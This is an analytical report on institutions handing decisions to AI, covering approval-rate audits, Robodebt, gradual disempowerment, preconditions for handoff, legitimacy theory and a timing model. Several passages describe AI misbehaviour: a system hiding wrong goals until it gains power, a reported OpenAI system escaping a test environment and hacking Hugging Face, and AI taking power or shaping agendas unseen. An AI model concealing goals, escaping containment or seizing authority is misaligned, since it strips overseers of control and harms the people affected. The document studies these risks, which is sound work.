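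Yu and colleagues offer three explanations: the AI had earned more trust, a growing backlog pushed reviewers towards approval, or reviewers had got into the habit of approving without looking closely. They favour habit, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose tended to be the ones who wrote fewer comments. But better code would also need fewer comments, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. A 42% approval rate does not look like automatic approval, so an auditor should track changes in the rate as well as how high it is.

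A slow response is also an unreliable sign of care. The typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 while comments were falling, probably because submissions waited longer in a queue. The benefits office should measure how long caseworkers have a file open rather than how long they take to reply.

According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work unattended more often but also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual, so experience doesn't always make people passive. Someone who approves routine steps in advance and intervenes at the right moment may supervise better than someone who clicks through every request.

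### What AI companies have handed over

AI companies have probably gone further than most institutions. Fortune (2026) reported that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. An automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which earlier checks had missed. But the reviewer may miss some of the same kinds of mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

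Writing code is different from deciding what to write. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take. They made only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change. (A Claude model did the counting.)

This division of labour looks sensible, but Rohde (2026) argues in *Delegation Without Living Governance* that a chief executive who sets a strategy has only nominal authority if AI carries it out through thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews. How serious this is depends on what those decisions are. A simple count gives naming a file the same weight as choosing who can read a customer database, though the second matters far more.

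AI is also getting better at judging what to do next in research. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone somewhat off course and asked Claude models what they would have done. Another Claude model then compared their answers with the researcher's actual next step. Ojha reports in *The Capitalist's Conscience* that it preferred the answers of a November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of an April 2026 model 64% of the time. The test favours the AI because it uses moments when the researcher had room to improve. It also measures what AI could decide, which may be more than researchers let it decide. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development in August is a more direct sign of delegation.

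In September Kokotajlo told the Senate that AI was writing almost all the code at the leading companies, with people managing the AI. If the companies automate the rest of their research, Kokotajlo expects people to become more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs. To understand what was happening, they would depend on explanations written by AI.

The testimony quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more and describes colleagues as increasingly dependent on AI models "even to perceive the world". This dependence is epistemic handoff, and it would make an audit much harder, because a board can't refuse a bad proposal if it never learns what is wrong with it. But Selsam is only one witness. The board-of-directors scenario is also a prediction, and even a badly informed board can sometimes dismiss a chief executive.

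### Two public bodies

An institution can hand over decisions without advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019, relied on simple arithmetic. Its software took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. People with irregular work could therefore seem to owe money when they didn't. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 such mismatches a year, but the automated system raised about 20,000 a week.

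Often no official checked the debts that the software calculated, so only the recipients were in a position to object, and they had to prove that the debt was wrong. The government took about three years from the first wave of public complaints to stop relying on averaged income alone. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million for some 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a royal commission condemned the scheme as unfair and illegal.

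The US Department of Veterans Affairs is a more recent but less certain case. In 2025 an engineer from the government's cost-cutting team used a language model to find contracts the department could cancel. In June of that year, ProPublica reported that the tool had marked more than 2,000 contracts as unnecessary. It had also valued over 1,000 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

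ProPublica identified at least two dozen marked contracts that the department had cancelled. This doesn't prove a handoff, because officials may have rejected most of the suggestions or had their own reasons for the ones they accepted. To settle the question, an auditor would need a record of who proposed each cancellation, who checked it and what they read.

### How handoff can happen without anyone choosing it

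Officials chose to introduce Robodebt, but a society could hand over far more without anyone choosing to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if AI improved steadily and never plotted against anyone.

The process might begin when a firm lets AI choose its suppliers because AI does it faster and better. Competitors that insist on close human oversight lose business, so they either do the same or go out of business. AI workers are also cheap to copy, never need rest, and escape many of the taxes and rules that apply to human labour. As people come to expect AI to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it, which leaves fewer people who could take the work back. In the benefits office, AI has already taken over the choice of which claims to inspect.

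Governments face similar pressures. They compete with rival states, and AI can administer programmes cheaply and doesn't take bribes or refuse orders as officials sometimes do. Kulveit and colleagues think that governments serve citizens partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers and staff. This dependence is less visible than elections but may give people more control over the state, and AI would weaken it without anyone voting to end it. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might resemble some oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. Firms that grew rich from AI could also use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which would speed up the handoff elsewhere.

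The competitive mechanism is convincing, since each manager can act sensibly and still contribute to an outcome that none of them wanted. The political mechanism is less certain. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a strong democracy, so dependence on taxpayers can't be all that keeps a government responsive.

The best criticism is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like this include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised to resist or redirect new technologies. The expectation of losing control could also set off a political conflict long before the process was complete, because how people interpret AI affects what they do about it.

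Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that the pressures reinforce one another. A government might try to protect human jobs while companies used their growing wealth to persuade it not to. Robodebt partly supports both sides. Recipients, journalists and lawyers eventually stopped it, as Jedlička would expect, but this took years and depended on courts with human judges. If courts also came to rely on AI, that kind of correction might be harder. The criticism therefore makes an uninterrupted loss of human power less likely, but it doesn't show that people would resist in time.

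Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, go further and argue that AI damages institutions even when people use it as its designers intended. The two law professors at Boston University are concerned with civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press, and describe three kinds of damage:

- AI erodes expertise. Staff lose skills that they no longer practise, and experienced people have fewer chances to pass on what they know.
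- It cuts short decisions, by removing the moments at which someone might reflect, object or take responsibility.
- It isolates people, who then lose the habit of working through disagreements and the sense of a shared purpose.

On this argument, an institution loses either way, because human skills lapse if the AI is right and somebody has to find and fix the mistake if it is wrong. Hartzog and Silbey also maintain that AI "can only look backwards", a claim that is harder to defend now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem. But their argument about expertise doesn't depend on that claim, because an office has less reason to keep up its own skills as AI improves.

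Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that the article seems to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, when real ones often work badly (reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*). Someone who can't afford a lawyer, for instance, has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. In Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, Paul Horwitz adds that trust in institutions and respect for their rules were declining well before AI. Horwitz thinks AI may be speeding up that decline, but still values the article for treating institutions as more than producers of services.

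Perlman's question seriously weakens the claim that AI is a "death sentence" for institutions, though skills may still be disappearing. An institution can answer the question for itself only if, before introducing AI, it records how well its staff make decisions. In the benefits office, caseworkers defer to the AI on 135 claims, which could make decisions worse or better depending on how many such claims they used to get wrong.

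## Setting the conditions for handing decisions to AI

An audit can show an institution which decisions it has already handed to AI, but not whether it should have. Before handing over more, the institution should decide what conditions the AI has to meet and how to check each one.

### The case for handing over

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. (Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought.) The essay expects AI to surpass people in three ways:

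- Virtue: evolution shaped people without regard to morality, but developers can train AI to be honest and compassionate, with no obvious upper limit.
- Competence: a world with superintelligence will face problems too hard for people, such as stopping small groups from using new technology to destroy a whole civilisation.
- Speed: some threats may develop faster than any person can decide what to do.

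The essay favours AI that reflects on ethics and changes its mind for good reasons over AI that preserves today's values. Most past societies tortured prisoners or oppressed people for their race or sex, so ours is probably making serious mistakes too. If people stayed in charge and only took advice from AI, they would often ignore that advice, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it.

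The argument from speed is the strongest, since computers already react faster than people. The argument from competence is good for problems whose answers can be checked. The evidence that AI is virtuous is much weaker. Bentham's Bulldog points out that AI models answer high-stakes questions more reasonably than most people would, but a model's answers don't show how it would use power.

### Six preconditions

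Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only after AI met six conditions. The essay suggests ways to check alignment, philosophical aptitude and performance at lower stakes. The other checks in the table are straightforward additions to the essay's suggestions.

| Condition | Possible check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: the AI is not secretly pursuing its own goals | Watch it in situations where it could misbehave; study its internal workings | Whether it is behaving well only until it has more power |
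| Philosophical aptitude: it reasons well about ethics | Ask philosophers to grade its arguments | Whether its conclusions are right |
| No lock-in: it does not fix its present values for good | Give it new arguments and see whether its views respond | Whether it would stay open-minded once in charge |
| Coherence: its preferences are stable | Offer the same choice in different words, months apart | Whether its preferences would stay stable in unfamiliar situations |
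| Intelligence: it is capable enough for the decision | Compare its decisions with experts' where the results are known | How good it is where nobody can check the answer |
| Testing: it has done well at lower stakes | Let it run a company, then advise on bigger decisions | Whether it would behave the same way at higher stakes |

Institutions can already test AI systems for coherence and many kinds of intelligence, but they can't yet establish whether a very capable system is aligned. Kokotajlo explains why in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An AI that had the wrong goals and understood its situation might hide them until it no longer needed to. Engineers normally make a product safe by finding failures and fixing them, which doesn't work when the failure is hidden. The same month as the interview, an OpenAI system broke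 out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. People discovered that failure and could learn from it, but they might not discover a hidden one in time.

Kokotajlo thinks researchers can probably solve alignment but will need more than a year, and that even a decade might be too short without help from AI. *AI 2040: Plan A*, his team's proposed agreement between the United States and China, would let a pause in development continue for as long as the problem remained unsolved. Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic and expects people to be able to verify alignment fairly soon after advanced AI arrives. One of the essay's reasons is that a misaligned superintelligence would eventually kill or disempower everyone, so survivors would know that theirs was aligned, but an institution can't use that test before it hands decisions to AI.

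Researchers can partly test AI models' philosophical aptitude, even though philosophers disagree about the answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, rated 951 critiques of arguments on subjects such as ethics and AI safety, then compared AI models' ratings with their own. Their method relies on the fact that people who disagree about a moral theory can often agree on whether an objection to it is good.

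One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The human raters scored this critique at or near zero because that premise only reports what someone believes. The hidden moral claim is in the second premise. Claude Opus 4 missed this and gave the critique 0.9 out of 1 for strength.

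More capable models generally did better, so philosophical skill may improve along with other abilities. But one researcher supplied about two thirds of the ratings, and a model that agrees with a few experts may share their mistakes. It is also unclear how people would grade an AI that is better at philosophy than they are.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models below doctoral students and above most undergraduates. The essay proposes that philosophers train an AI to be slightly better at philosophy than they are, that this AI grade the next one, and so on. This works only if each grader can recognise reasoning better than its own. Even then, a brilliant Kantian and a brilliant utilitarian might earn the same grade while reaching opposite conclusions. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, doubted that AI grading AI would work as well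 as the plan requires.

Another proposal, from Carl Shulman, is to build several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways, test them on questions with checkable answers, and trust the one that does best on ethics too. But ways of reasoning that work in physics may not work in ethics, which may also depend on having the right intuitions to begin with. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60% that anyone could ever build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, but expects AI to come closer than people in any case.

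The conditions also conflict. An alignment test can only measure an AI's current values, but the condition against lock-in requires that those values be able to change, so an institution that accepts both can't know what the AI will value in ten years. Bentham's Bulldog would deal with this by judging how well the AI reasons instead of what it currently believes. The handover would then depend entirely on the test of philosophical aptitude.

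### Trust too early, decisions too late

An AI can be completely trustworthy and still be the wrong choice to make decisions. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo compares choosing such an AI to a charity's board choosing a chief executive. The board should reject a candidate who might lie to it, get rivals removed and become impossible to dismiss. It should also reject a candidate who would obey every instruction but whose different values or greater willingness to take risks could lead the charity in a direction the board never wanted.

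A commenter on the draft listed three requirements for handing decisions over to AI completely. The AI must be wise and competent on open-ended questions whose answers are extremely hard to check. It must genuinely try to do what people want on those questions. It must also not seek power for itself. Most discussion of AI takeover focuses on power-seeking, but the commenter thought that wisdom and genuine effort might be harder to achieve.

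Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, expects most leaders of AI programmes to hand over trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and decisions too late, after human approval has become mostly an obstacle. For a time, AI might be able to take over the world because it ran its own data centres and improved itself, while people still handled problems that it could solve faster and better. The team isn't confident in this prediction, and the comparison with the chief executive suggests that such a period might be reasonable if the AI was honest but had doubtful judgement.

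The prediction about trust is easier to believe than the one about decisions, because AI companies gain an advantage by letting AI do more of their research now, and nobody can yet rule out hidden misalignment. Trusting AI early is sometimes still the best option. Kokotajlo gives the example of two rival powers in a dangerous arms race, who can't trust each other to keep an agreement but could trust suitably designed AI to enforce it. The prediction about decisions assumes that AI will have better judgement than the people it replaces. An institution can measure this for routine decisions, but it has no good way to tell whether it is being too cautious about handing over decisions on strategy or ethics.

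### Whether people would lose their say

If AI made most important decisions, people would have little say in how they were governed, even if the AI governed well. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control might deny a say to far more beings. Future computers might run enormous numbers of conscious "digital minds", and people might ignore their interests as earlier societies ignored outsiders. Giving those minds political rights would also hand over control, because they would soon outnumber human voters.

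This reply depends on digital minds being conscious and numerous, which nobody knows. Even if they are, the reply shows only that someone should protect them. The essay points out that children can't vote and that few people object, but the law still protects children. Letting digital minds vote would also let anyone who could copy a mind create more voters.

The essay also suggests a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so they would lose hardly anything they value. But under the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of freedom, you are not free if someone has the power to interfere arbitrarily in your life, even if they never use it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this to rule by a superintelligence, which would dominate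 people who couldn't effectively challenge it, however kind it was. People who kept the solar system only because AI let them would be dominated in this way.

The most important reply is that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them. We already elect representatives instead of voting on everything, and few people think the public should choose which cancer treatments to develop. Rost counters this by citing the political philosopher David Estlund, who calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy." A doctor may know which operation is best for a patient, but the patient still decides whether to have it.

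Voters can dismiss their representatives. Legislatures can delegate to central banks and regulators because they can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. If AI understood its overseers far better than they understood it, several safeguards might fail at once, because each depends on overseers being able to follow what the AI was doing.

Estlund's argument shows that making better decisions isn't enough to give AI authority, but it leaves open whether people could vote to grant it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) is stricter. It holds that the chain of authority behind a decision has to end with a human, and that if it ends with an algorithm, nobody has authorised the decision. Requiring a person's signature may not help, because the better the system performs, the harder it is to second-guess.

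A defender of handoff could answer that the decisions are still people's own because people wrote the rules the AI follows. That is reasonable for a licence to open a café, where the rules settle most cases, but much less convincing if the only rule is to do whatever is morally best. Even if the AI's decisions are excellent, people might also lose something by not making them together. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that algorithms leave fewer occasions for people to meet as equals, exchange arguments and reach a shared decision.

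The theory most favourable to handing decisions to AI comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People must be able to judge the authority's record, even if they don't understand its reasoning. The case for handing over a decision is therefore strongest where the people affected can see how earlier decisions turned out. Decisions about thousands of licences could meet this condition, but decisions about how to use distant galaxies could not.

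### Who controls the AI

If AI made everyone's decisions, a company or government could use it to seize power. Bentham's Bulldog proposes two safeguards. Governments could ban any highly influential AI from serving one party's narrow interests, perhaps by building it through an international project. Or they could require the leading AI models from several companies to agree on a plan before anyone acted on it.

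Agreement between models is a weak safeguard if only a few companies build them, because those companies could conspire or their models could share blind spots. Owners can also rewrite an AI's values, which nobody can do to a judge. An owner could build an AI virtuous enough to meet the conditions, wait until it had power and then change it. The list therefore needs a seventh condition, that nobody can secretly alter the AI after it has passed the tests. Since someone still has to be able to correct its mistakes, several independent bodies should have to approve each change publicly.

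### Getting decisions back

Bentham's Bulldog also responds to the worry that handoff can't be undone, arguing that keeping power in human hands can be irreversible too, since people have kept harmful institutions for very long periods. That is true, but a government that waits a year can normally still hand over the decision next year, while one that hands it over now can take it back only if the AI allows this and people still know how to do the work. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an early handoff should ideally be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention.

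Handback, the return of decisions to people, might also happen by the AI's own choice. The AI might conclude that people had handed over decisions too hastily, without broad agreement or because they exaggerated an outside danger. It might have finished a limited task, such as ending an arms race. Or it might be unable to go further without becoming so capable that it could no longer vouch for its own behaviour. An AI that noticed its own values were wrong might even be honest enough to step down, though that is a lot to expect of a misaligned system. Handback is likely enough that countries should keep the legislatures, courts and ministries that would have to take over again.

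Those institutions may survive but become unable to do the work. People learn to judge difficult decisions by making them. An official who only reviews an AI's proposals never has to think of the options, choose between them under pressure, or carry the choice through. Their comments may still sound competent years after they have lost the skill. This problem gets worse as the AI improves, because nothing exposes the loss and practice without AI looks like a waste of money.

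Legitimacy can erode in a similar way. According to *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), an institution may keep producing safe results while losing the habits that keep its authority accountable. An institution that wants to be able to take decisions back from the AI therefore has to have its staff practise making them while the AI is still working well.

### An agency that issues licences

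Suppose an agency decides 20,000 licence applications a year from cafés and small food shops. Its 40 officers each handle 500. The agency wants AI to decide some applications without an officer's approval, and it sets these rules before it begins.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Stakes | AI decides only on cafés and small shops. Officers still decide on riskier businesses, such as shellfish processors. |
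| Reversibility | Officers can suspend a licence within a day and overturn a refusal within two weeks. |
| Evidence | Specialists recheck decisions by AI and by officers without knowing who made them. |
| Appeal | An officer decides again from the original documents, without seeing the AI's answer. |
| Trial share | AI decides 10% of applications, chosen at random. |
| Expansion | The share rises to 30% if AI makes clearly fewer errors than officers, makes no dangerous ones, and officers pass a test of their unaided work. It drops back if AI later fails. |
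| Unaided work | Officers always decide at least 20% of applications without AI, also chosen at random. |

Canada's federal government already has rules of this kind. They cover eligibility for permits and require departments to provide a way to challenge decisions, according to the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* put decisions with brief, reversible effects at the lowest of four levels and those with permanent, irreversible effects at the highest. The rules apply even if an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. This is sensible because a department could otherwise avoid the rules by having someone sign whatever the AI recommended.

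The agency also has to give applicants reasons. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law, under which judges oversee agencies that know far more than the judges do. A judge who can't tell whether an agency's decision was correct can still check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. The licensing agency can test an AI's reasons directly. If the AI refuses a café's application and cites a missing ventilation certificate, staff can add one to a copy and see whether the answer changes.

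Reasons and appeals matter even if they reveal few errors. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that agencies undermine the state's right to govern through law when they use AI in ways that weaken reasons and appeals. If the agency had an officer sign every decision instead of providing these, the signature could reassure applicants without giving them any real protection. Boehmer (2024) notes that people generally see decisions by algorithms as less legitimate, and that adding a human may make them seem more legitimate even if the decisions get worse.

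After a year, the AI has decided 2,000 applications. Specialists find errors in 50 of those decisions (2.5%) and in 80 of a random 2,000 made by officers (4%). The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.6, so the AI is very probably more accurate. With only 200 applications on each side, the same error rates would have left it unclear which was more accurate. Appeals couldn't have settled the question because people don't appeal when they are wrongly granted a licence.

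The agency can now estimate how many extra mistakes would result from handing decisions to AI too late. If AI decided the 80% of applications that the rules allow it to decide, it would make about 240 fewer mistakes a year than officers would on the same 16,000 cases.

Dangerous mistakes are harder to rule out because they are rare. Even if specialists found none in the 2,000 decisions, the true rate could be as high as 0.15%, or 24 a year across 16,000 applications. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one a year, the agency would need about 48,000 decisions without a dangerous mistake, which would take 24 years at the trial's rate of 2,000 a year. The agency therefore can't rely on the AI's record alone and also has to limit the harm from any one mistake, by excluding riskier businesses and suspending licences quickly.

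Each of the 40 officers decides about 100 applications a year without AI. Because the agency chooses these at random, officers practise on the normal mix of easy and hard cases, and their results show whether the AI is still better than they are. But practice doesn't ensure that the agency has enough officers to manage without the AI. If the agency cut its staff to ten and then had to switch the AI off, those officers could decide only 5,000 applications a year. If it took a year to train replacements, 15,000 applicants would be left waiting. The agency has to either keep more officers, which means giving up some of the savings from AI, or prepare an emergency measure, such as extending existing licences automatically.

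### Military and constitutional decisions

The agency can learn from thousands of similar cases and correct most of its mistakes. A defence ministry can't randomly assign some wars to AI and compare the results. It can run exercises and simulations, but a real enemy may behave differently and will adapt to whatever the AI does. Once a missile strike has killed people, suspending or appealing the decision can't undo the harm.

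Speed makes human approval harder in war as well. If a missile defence system has only seconds to respond, an officer who has to approve each shot may do little more than press a button. People must then make the important decision earlier, by choosing where the system may operate and what it may fire at. Caputo suggests that people should design the rules for autonomous military AI themselves, or closely direct any AI that does so, because lives depend on those rules.

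Constitutional decisions can remove the means of correcting them. If an AI changed who could vote or who could switch it off, the people who objected might have no lawful way to reverse it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* holds that a decision which prevents future challenge is not fully legitimate. A trial would help little, because countries rarely make such decisions and people disagree about what a good result would be. AI could still advise legislators by finding contradictions in a draft or predicting its effects.

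The requirements to give the true reasons for decisions and to have people regularly work without AI still apply. Commanders need to be able to fight without AI if an enemy disables it, and legislators need to be able to write and debate a law themselves. But better procedures may not be enough if AI becomes far more capable than the people it governs. Rost thinks careful design might limit the scope of AI's authority and help institutions survive its failure. It would not let citizens follow reasoning beyond their understanding or give them real control over a permanently superior ruler. Rost believes solving those problems will take new political theory.

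## Judging whether handoff matters more than the date of arrival

An institution that sets conditions for handing decisions to AI, and keeps to them, may not need to know when advanced AI will arrive. It can wait until the AI meets the conditions, whether that happens in 2030 or 2050. This suggests that policymakers should spend less time on timelines and more on handoff. Set out as an argument, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

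1. What makes advanced AI decisive for society is largely the authority people give it.
2. Institutions can give AI that authority before AGI exists, or withhold it afterwards.
3. Institutions have more control over this choice than over the date when AGI arrives.
4. Policy should therefore attend to handoff first.

### Who makes the argument

No single source makes the full argument. The closest is AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, which Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2025. They argue that a company announcing AGI would not be "an actionable event" for governments or businesses, because an AI system's effects depend on how much power people let it have. That covers the first two premises, but they advise policymakers to help industries adopt AI productively and safely, which falls short of putting handoff first.

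*Beyond the AGI Spectacle* comes closer to concluding that handoff matters more than the date of arrival. It calls the date of AGI the wrong question and suggests that people will realise only in retrospect that they crossed a line by gradually handing authority to systems they no longer fully understood. The essay offers this as a suspicion, so it is more useful as a statement of the view than as evidence for it.

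Other writers set the date aside for narrower reasons. Rohde treats delegation as the central problem and declines to predict timelines, but that omission does not imply that timelines are unimportant. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, sets the date aside on the grounds that a pause would be right on any timeline, a reason unrelated to handoff. A commenter replied that narrower forecasts of when the most important decisions will be made would be "incredibly useful", and that forecasting has already brought AI risk to the attention of people in government.

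The best reason to reject the conclusion is Ord's point, in the essay for Forethought, that transformative AI would probably disrupt unfinished plans. A plan to limit handoff that takes ten years to set up may never take effect if AI transforms the world in five.

### Does AI need permission?

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. For example, they say that however capable an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job unless people let it run large experiments on patients. They think people shouldn't and won't allow this.

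The distinction is sound, but AI can gain influence without anyone granting it formal authority. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes three ways this could happen in a decision-making group. AI might replace the people, join the group, or choose which options the group sees. In the third case, people still cast every vote but never hear about the options the AI left out. Somebody chose to let AI draw up the list, though they may have thought they were only buying a research tool. The premise is therefore true only if "authority" includes control of the agenda.

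A more serious objection is that capable AI might take power that nobody gave it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the view that AI is a tool people can control without technical breakthroughs, and events this year support the paper's position. In July, for example, an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face without anyone's authorisation.

The best reply is that even an AI with bad intentions needs computers, passwords, and either money or people to act for it, and institutions can restrict all of these. This reply is good when the AI is roughly as capable as the people guarding it, but it gets weaker as AI becomes better at finding security holes.

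A defender could say instead that a company that trains such a system has already made a trust handoff, since it relies on the AI not to escape. That would preserve the premise but defeat the argument, because handoff would then happen when the AI arrives, and nobody could control the date of one without the other. So the argument applies only to AI that people can still contain.

### Can institutions refuse?

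Institutions can hand over decisions before AGI exists, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed. It is harder to know whether they could keep making decisions themselves once AGI exists.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that businesses have strong incentives not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, as with self-driving cars, and that regulation can add to these incentives where necessary. Yet according to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan also expects AI to take over most of the decisions that a chief executive such as Tim Cook makes.

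These two positions are compatible if the chief executive can take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the rules. On its account, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it, though they might still be numerous and rich. An institution therefore needs to refuse only the delegation it can't reverse, as refusing all delegation would be hopeless.

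A society that hands decisions to AI may not notice in time that it is losing the ability to take them back. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses the mathematics of group decisions to track which combinations of people and AIs can settle a question, and how this changes as AIs join. It reports that several theories predict a threshold beyond which people no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to recover their role, but that there is no widely accepted measure of how far human agency has eroded.

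Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and thinks that even a gradual handoff would involve some distinct decisions, such as whether to give AI control of the legal system. Governments could watch for those decisions, but judges may have relied on AI for years by the time a parliament votes on whether it should run the courts.

Competition is the main reason to doubt that institutions can refuse to hand over control to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes armed forces losing control through small, sensible decisions, because a modern force without AI would be outmatched. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure throughout the economy, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They add that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, since the pressure comes from competition rather than from the AI.

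One reply is that competition doesn't affect every institution equally. A licensing agency, for example, has no rival that will take its applicants if it works more slowly. Another is that where firms do compete, a rule that binds all of them removes the disadvantage of being careful. Both replies are convincing for courts, regulators and many domestic industries, but weak for armed forces, because a country can't pass laws for its rivals and would need an agreement that both sides could check. Kapoor and Narayanan leave military AI out of their essay, so their optimism about incentives doesn't extend to armed forces, which are the hardest case.

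Fear of a short timeline can cause handoff, in which case the date and the handoff aren't separate problems. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* supposes that leaders would hand over control to AIs because they thought they had too little time to deal with some outside danger, such as a rival's superintelligence. It also suggests that the AIs might then slow the race, perhaps within a couple of weeks, because they would negotiate better than people and might be easier to trust. That is possible, but it wouldn't help a government that wants to keep making its own decisions until it knows the AI is safe.

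### Is handoff easier to control than the date?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the best support for the third premise. Bostrom, a philosopher, divides the time until launch into two parts:

time until launch = time until AGI is possible + deliberate pause before deployment

The time until AGI is possible depends mainly on how hard the technical problem is and on investment driven by intense competition. The length of the pause after that may depend more on the choices of a few company leaders or officials. Bostrom also argues that a small change in the length of the pause probably matters more than an equal change in the time before it, because safety research should go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. In this model, safety progress is very rapid for some weeks or months after AGI becomes possible and fast for about another year.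 It then returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years before becoming very slow.

This is a good reason to care about what happens after arrival, but it doesn't establish the premise, for two reasons. Bostrom is writing about deployment, and a company can deploy an AI widely without letting it make important decisions. Bostrom also says only that the pause would be a deliberate choice in some scenarios, and lists many ways it could go wrong, such as coming too early and discrediting the next pause, or pushing development into secret military programmes.

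In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) doubt that anyone controls either the handoff or the date of arrival. They argue that forces nobody chose, such as markets and arms races, still mostly determine the world's long-term direction. To steer deliberately, powerful actors would have to see far ahead, care about the distant future and coordinate, and they currently do little of this. AI could help with foresight and coordination, but it could also intensify competition and leave less room for choice, or end up steering "with or without our consent".

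Whether handoff matters more than the date of arrival depends largely on who is choosing. It obviously does for a benefits office, which has complete control over whether AI decides its claims and none over when AGI arrives. It is much less obvious for a country with leading AI companies. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems, while millions of firms and public bodies decide how far to rely on them, so a government would have fewer organisations to regulate if it tried to slow development than if it tried to limit handoff everywhere.

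### A model of handoff timing

A small model shows how much difference control over handoff would make. Suppose AI becomes capable enough to take over important decisions in 2029, 2035 or 2045. Suppose also that the safeguards needed for a safe handoff will be ready in 2033, and that any handoff before then fails. The last column uses the three invented advisers' pooled forecast, which assigns 25% to the earliest window (represented by 2029), 30% to the middle one (2035) and 45% to the latest (2045).

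| When institutions hand over | AI capable in 2029 | AI capable in 2035 | AI capable in 2045 | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before AI is capable | 2026: fails | 2032: fails | 2042: works | 55% |
| One year after AI is capable | 2030: fails | 2036: works | 2046: works | 25% |
| Once AI is capable and safeguards are ready | 2033: works | 2035: works | 2045: works | 0% |
| The same rule, but it holds only half the time under pressure | Fails half the time | Works | Works | 12.5% |

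With the same forecast, the chance of failure ranges from 0% to 55% depending on when institutions hand over. (The model is generous to the hasty institutions in the first row. It counts their 2042 handoff as a success because safeguards exist, although the AI would still be three years from being good at the job.)

If institutions follow the waiting rule perfectly, it makes no difference when AI arrives. If they sometimes break it by handing over a year after AI is capable, the chance of failure is:

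chance of failure = chance of early arrival × chance that the rule breaks

| How often the rule holds | Early's forecast | Pooled forecast | Late's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Half the time | 25% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Nine times in ten | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
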